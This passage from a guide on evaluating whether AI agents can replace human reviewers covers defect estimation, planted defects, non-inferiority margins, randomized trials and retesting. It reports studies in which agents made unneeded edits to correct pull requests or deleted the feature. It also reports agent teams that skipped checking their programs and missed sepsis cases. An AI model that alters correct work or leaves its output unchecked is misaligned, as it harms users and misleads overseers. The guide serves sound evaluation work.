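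A rough estimate may still be enough for a decision. El Emam and Laitenberger suggest judging these estimates by whether they lead a team to the right decision about repeating an inspection. If the shop wants people and agents together to find at least 70 percent of functional defects, the 90 they found are enough if the total is 105 or 121, but not if it is 140. Few companies seem to have tried this. A survey by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most software research on the method had evaluated estimators, and called for more experience in applying it.

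### Step 4: Plant defects and check for false alarms

Planted defects give an exact total, so they can reveal blind spots shared by people and agents, which capture-recapture can't. The shop plants 40 defects in copies of old tickets and pull requests. Some are missing rules that someone once added in grooming, and others are bugs that originally took months to find. People find 22 and agents find 18, including 14 that both find. Together they find 26 of the 40, so both miss the other 14.

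The team can also use these results to check the capture-recapture formula from step 3. The formula gives 28 defects when there were really 40, so its estimate is 30 percent too low for defects like these.

*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to plant bugs automatically. A coding agent adds a bug to code that an existing test runs. The system then rebuilds the program, keeps the bug only if the test now fails, and hides the test. The researchers made 1,300 cases from six Java projects for about $16,500, or roughly $13 each. Two language models had difficulty telling the planted changes from past changes that had caused bugs.

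The method suits functional defects, but it keeps only bugs that a test can detect. It therefore produces few of the unique catches that the shop most needs to study, and someone has to plant the missing rules by hand.

Briand and colleagues trace the use of planted defects with capture-recapture to Harlan Mills at IBM in 1972, and cite a later argument by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. An agent's catch rate on planted defects may therefore overstate its catch rate on natural ones. A comparison of people and agents on planted defects should be more trustworthy, unless the defects are easier for one than for the other. Using defects from the team's own history probably reduces this problem.

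The shop also needs cases where nothing is wrong, because an agent that objects to everything would have a perfect retention rate. It chooses 100 changes that have caused no known trouble for a year. The agents flag 30 of them, and people who check the flags judge 12 to be real problems and 18 to be false alarms. The equivalent cases for triage are real bugs that the agent should accept, and for grooming they are tickets that need no further questions.

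If agents can edit code, the team should inspect their edits. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64 percent of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80 percent and removed the feature in the other 20 percent. When the agents worked with an automatic rule checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests is a small sample, and telling agents to fix code implies that something is wrong with it, but many companies' pipelines probably give agents a similar instruction.

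### Step 5: Fix the largest acceptable loss in advance

The team now has to decide whether a retention rate of 80 percent is good enough. It should have set a minimum rate before seeing any results, because people who already want to use the agents will find it easy to argue that a 20 percent loss is acceptable.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a cheaper treatment is nearly as good as the usual one. They choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, and the new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is within that margin. A small test is harder to pass because its interval is wider. If the shop had replayed only 30 cases and recovered 24, the retention rate would still be 80 percent, but the interval would run from 63 to 90 percent, so the team couldn't rule out losing more than a third of the catches.

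By contrast, a team that looks only for a statistically significant difference between people and agents is more likely to approve the agents if it tests fewer cases.

Suppose the shop sets its margin at 25 percent. If every catch counts equally, the agents barely pass, because the interval for the loss runs from 16 to 25 percent. But a misleading variable name would then matter as much as exposing a customer's orders. The shop therefore gives a severe catch 10 points, a moderate one 3 and a minor one 1:

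| Severity | Catches | Recovered | Points possible | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 12 | 200 | 80 |
| Moderate | 80 | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Minor | 200 | 168 | 200 | 32 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 640 | 172 |

The weighted loss is 27 percent, with an interval of roughly 19 to 35 percent, so the agents fail. The interval is wider than before because much of the result depends on 20 severe cases.

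The weights are partly arbitrary, which is another reason the shop should choose them in advance. It could base them on what past errors of each severity cost. It could also set a separate limit for each important category, since even a weighted average can hide the loss of nearly all the catches in one category. The human comparison can help to set the margin. The colleagues' results imply that a second person would lose about 15 percent of the catches, so most people would also fail a test with a 5 percent margin.

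The team should also decide in advance whether an agent's new catches can make up for the ones it loses. The shop's agents found 30 functional defects that people had missed, but lost 20 that people had caught. The answer may differ between low-risk code and code that controls access to orders.

### Step 6: Remove people from a random part of the work

Suppose the shop keeps people in grooming, improves its review agents, and passes the test on a new set of cases. It then runs the agents alongside people for a month. Reviewers don't see the agents' findings until they have finished their own reviews, so the findings can't influence what the reviewers look at. The month also tests what a replay can't, for example whether the agents have the right permissions and finish on time.

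The shop then excludes its riskiest changes and assigns each of the others by coin toss, either to an agent alone or to an agent and a human reviewer. This avoids RADAR's selection problem, because both groups contain equally risky changes on average. The result applies only to the kinds of change the shop included.

Developers may reasonably worry about the test's effect on the product. In Porter and colleagues' experiment at Lucent, the team asked what would happen if an arrangement cost too much or took too long. The researchers agreed beforehand to stop any arrangement that proved ineffective, and used simulations to decide how many inspections they needed to judge that. The shop might likewise agree to stop if the agents let through two severe defects.

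The obvious measure of success is the number of production incidents, but most teams would have to wait far too long for a result. For two groups of equal size, the number of changes needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). If 0.10 percent of changes cause an incident with human review and 0.15 percent do without it, the shop needs about 78,000 changes in each group. At 50 changes a week, that would take 60 years.

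Anthropic makes more than 30,000 changes a day, so it could collect enough of them in less than a week, but it would then have to wait for the incidents to appear. Most teams can learn very little from a few months without an incident about whether agents catch the same errors as people.

The shop can get an answer sooner by counting the defects that experienced developers find in merged changes, because these are more common. The developers review changes from both groups without being told which group each came from. If they find a defect in 10 percent of the changes that people had reviewed and 15 percent of the others, the shop needs only about 680 changes per group. That would take around six months if all its changes were eligible. The developers will miss some defects, but this should affect both groups about equally.

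### Testing the whole pipeline

Agents that each pass a test of their own step may still fail when they work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

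In the team version, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59% of sepsis cases fewer, measured in percentage points, than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers can't assume a pipeline is safe because it had one good result or uses a stronger model.

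In the sepsis task, the agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem if they discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage.

This explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for a statistically insignificant 16 percent. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random but only observed how much they checked, so the analysis can't prove that less checking caused the gap. They also tested only Claude models. The tasks forced agents to trade safety against cost, so the scores don't measure how many ordinary bugs a team would miss. But the same problem could easily occur in a software pipeline, where each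 agent finishes its own part and none tests the result.

Having agents review one another's parts didn't consistently close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This still only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

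The shop can test its pipeline by giving the agents the original requests from its 60 grooming cases and letting them take each one through to merged code. In step 2, the grooming agent raised the problem in 35 of the 60 cases, but the finished software is right in only 28. In nine cases, a later agent dropped or misread the clarification, and in two, the reviewing agent noticed a problem that the grooming agent had missed. The shop couldn't have calculated the 28 from its separate tests. It could now make one agent responsible for comparing the finished feature with the customer's request, then rerun the 60 cases to see whether that helps.

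### Retesting after model updates

The results apply only to the pipeline version the team tested. A new model, new instructions or access to a new tool could change which errors the agents catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends re-auditing clinicians' and models' errors on the same cases after every change, and says this will probably be hardest where vendors update their products often. Software teams face much the same problem, so they should keep the old model version available until they have tested the new one, if the vendor allows it.

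The team should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose an update raises the shop's total from 240 recovered catches to 250. The new version might have gained 25 catches and lost 15 that the old one made, and some of those 15 might be of severe errors. The team should run each version several times, because results vary between runs.

The original test cases also become less useful over time, as people adjust the agents' instructions in response to earlier results and as the code and the customers' needs change. Once agents have taken over a handoff, people no longer make catches there that could serve as new test cases. The shop can solve this by having people keep handling a random 5 percent of the work without first seeing what the agents found. Their catches supply new cases, and they keep some practice at a job they may have to take back.
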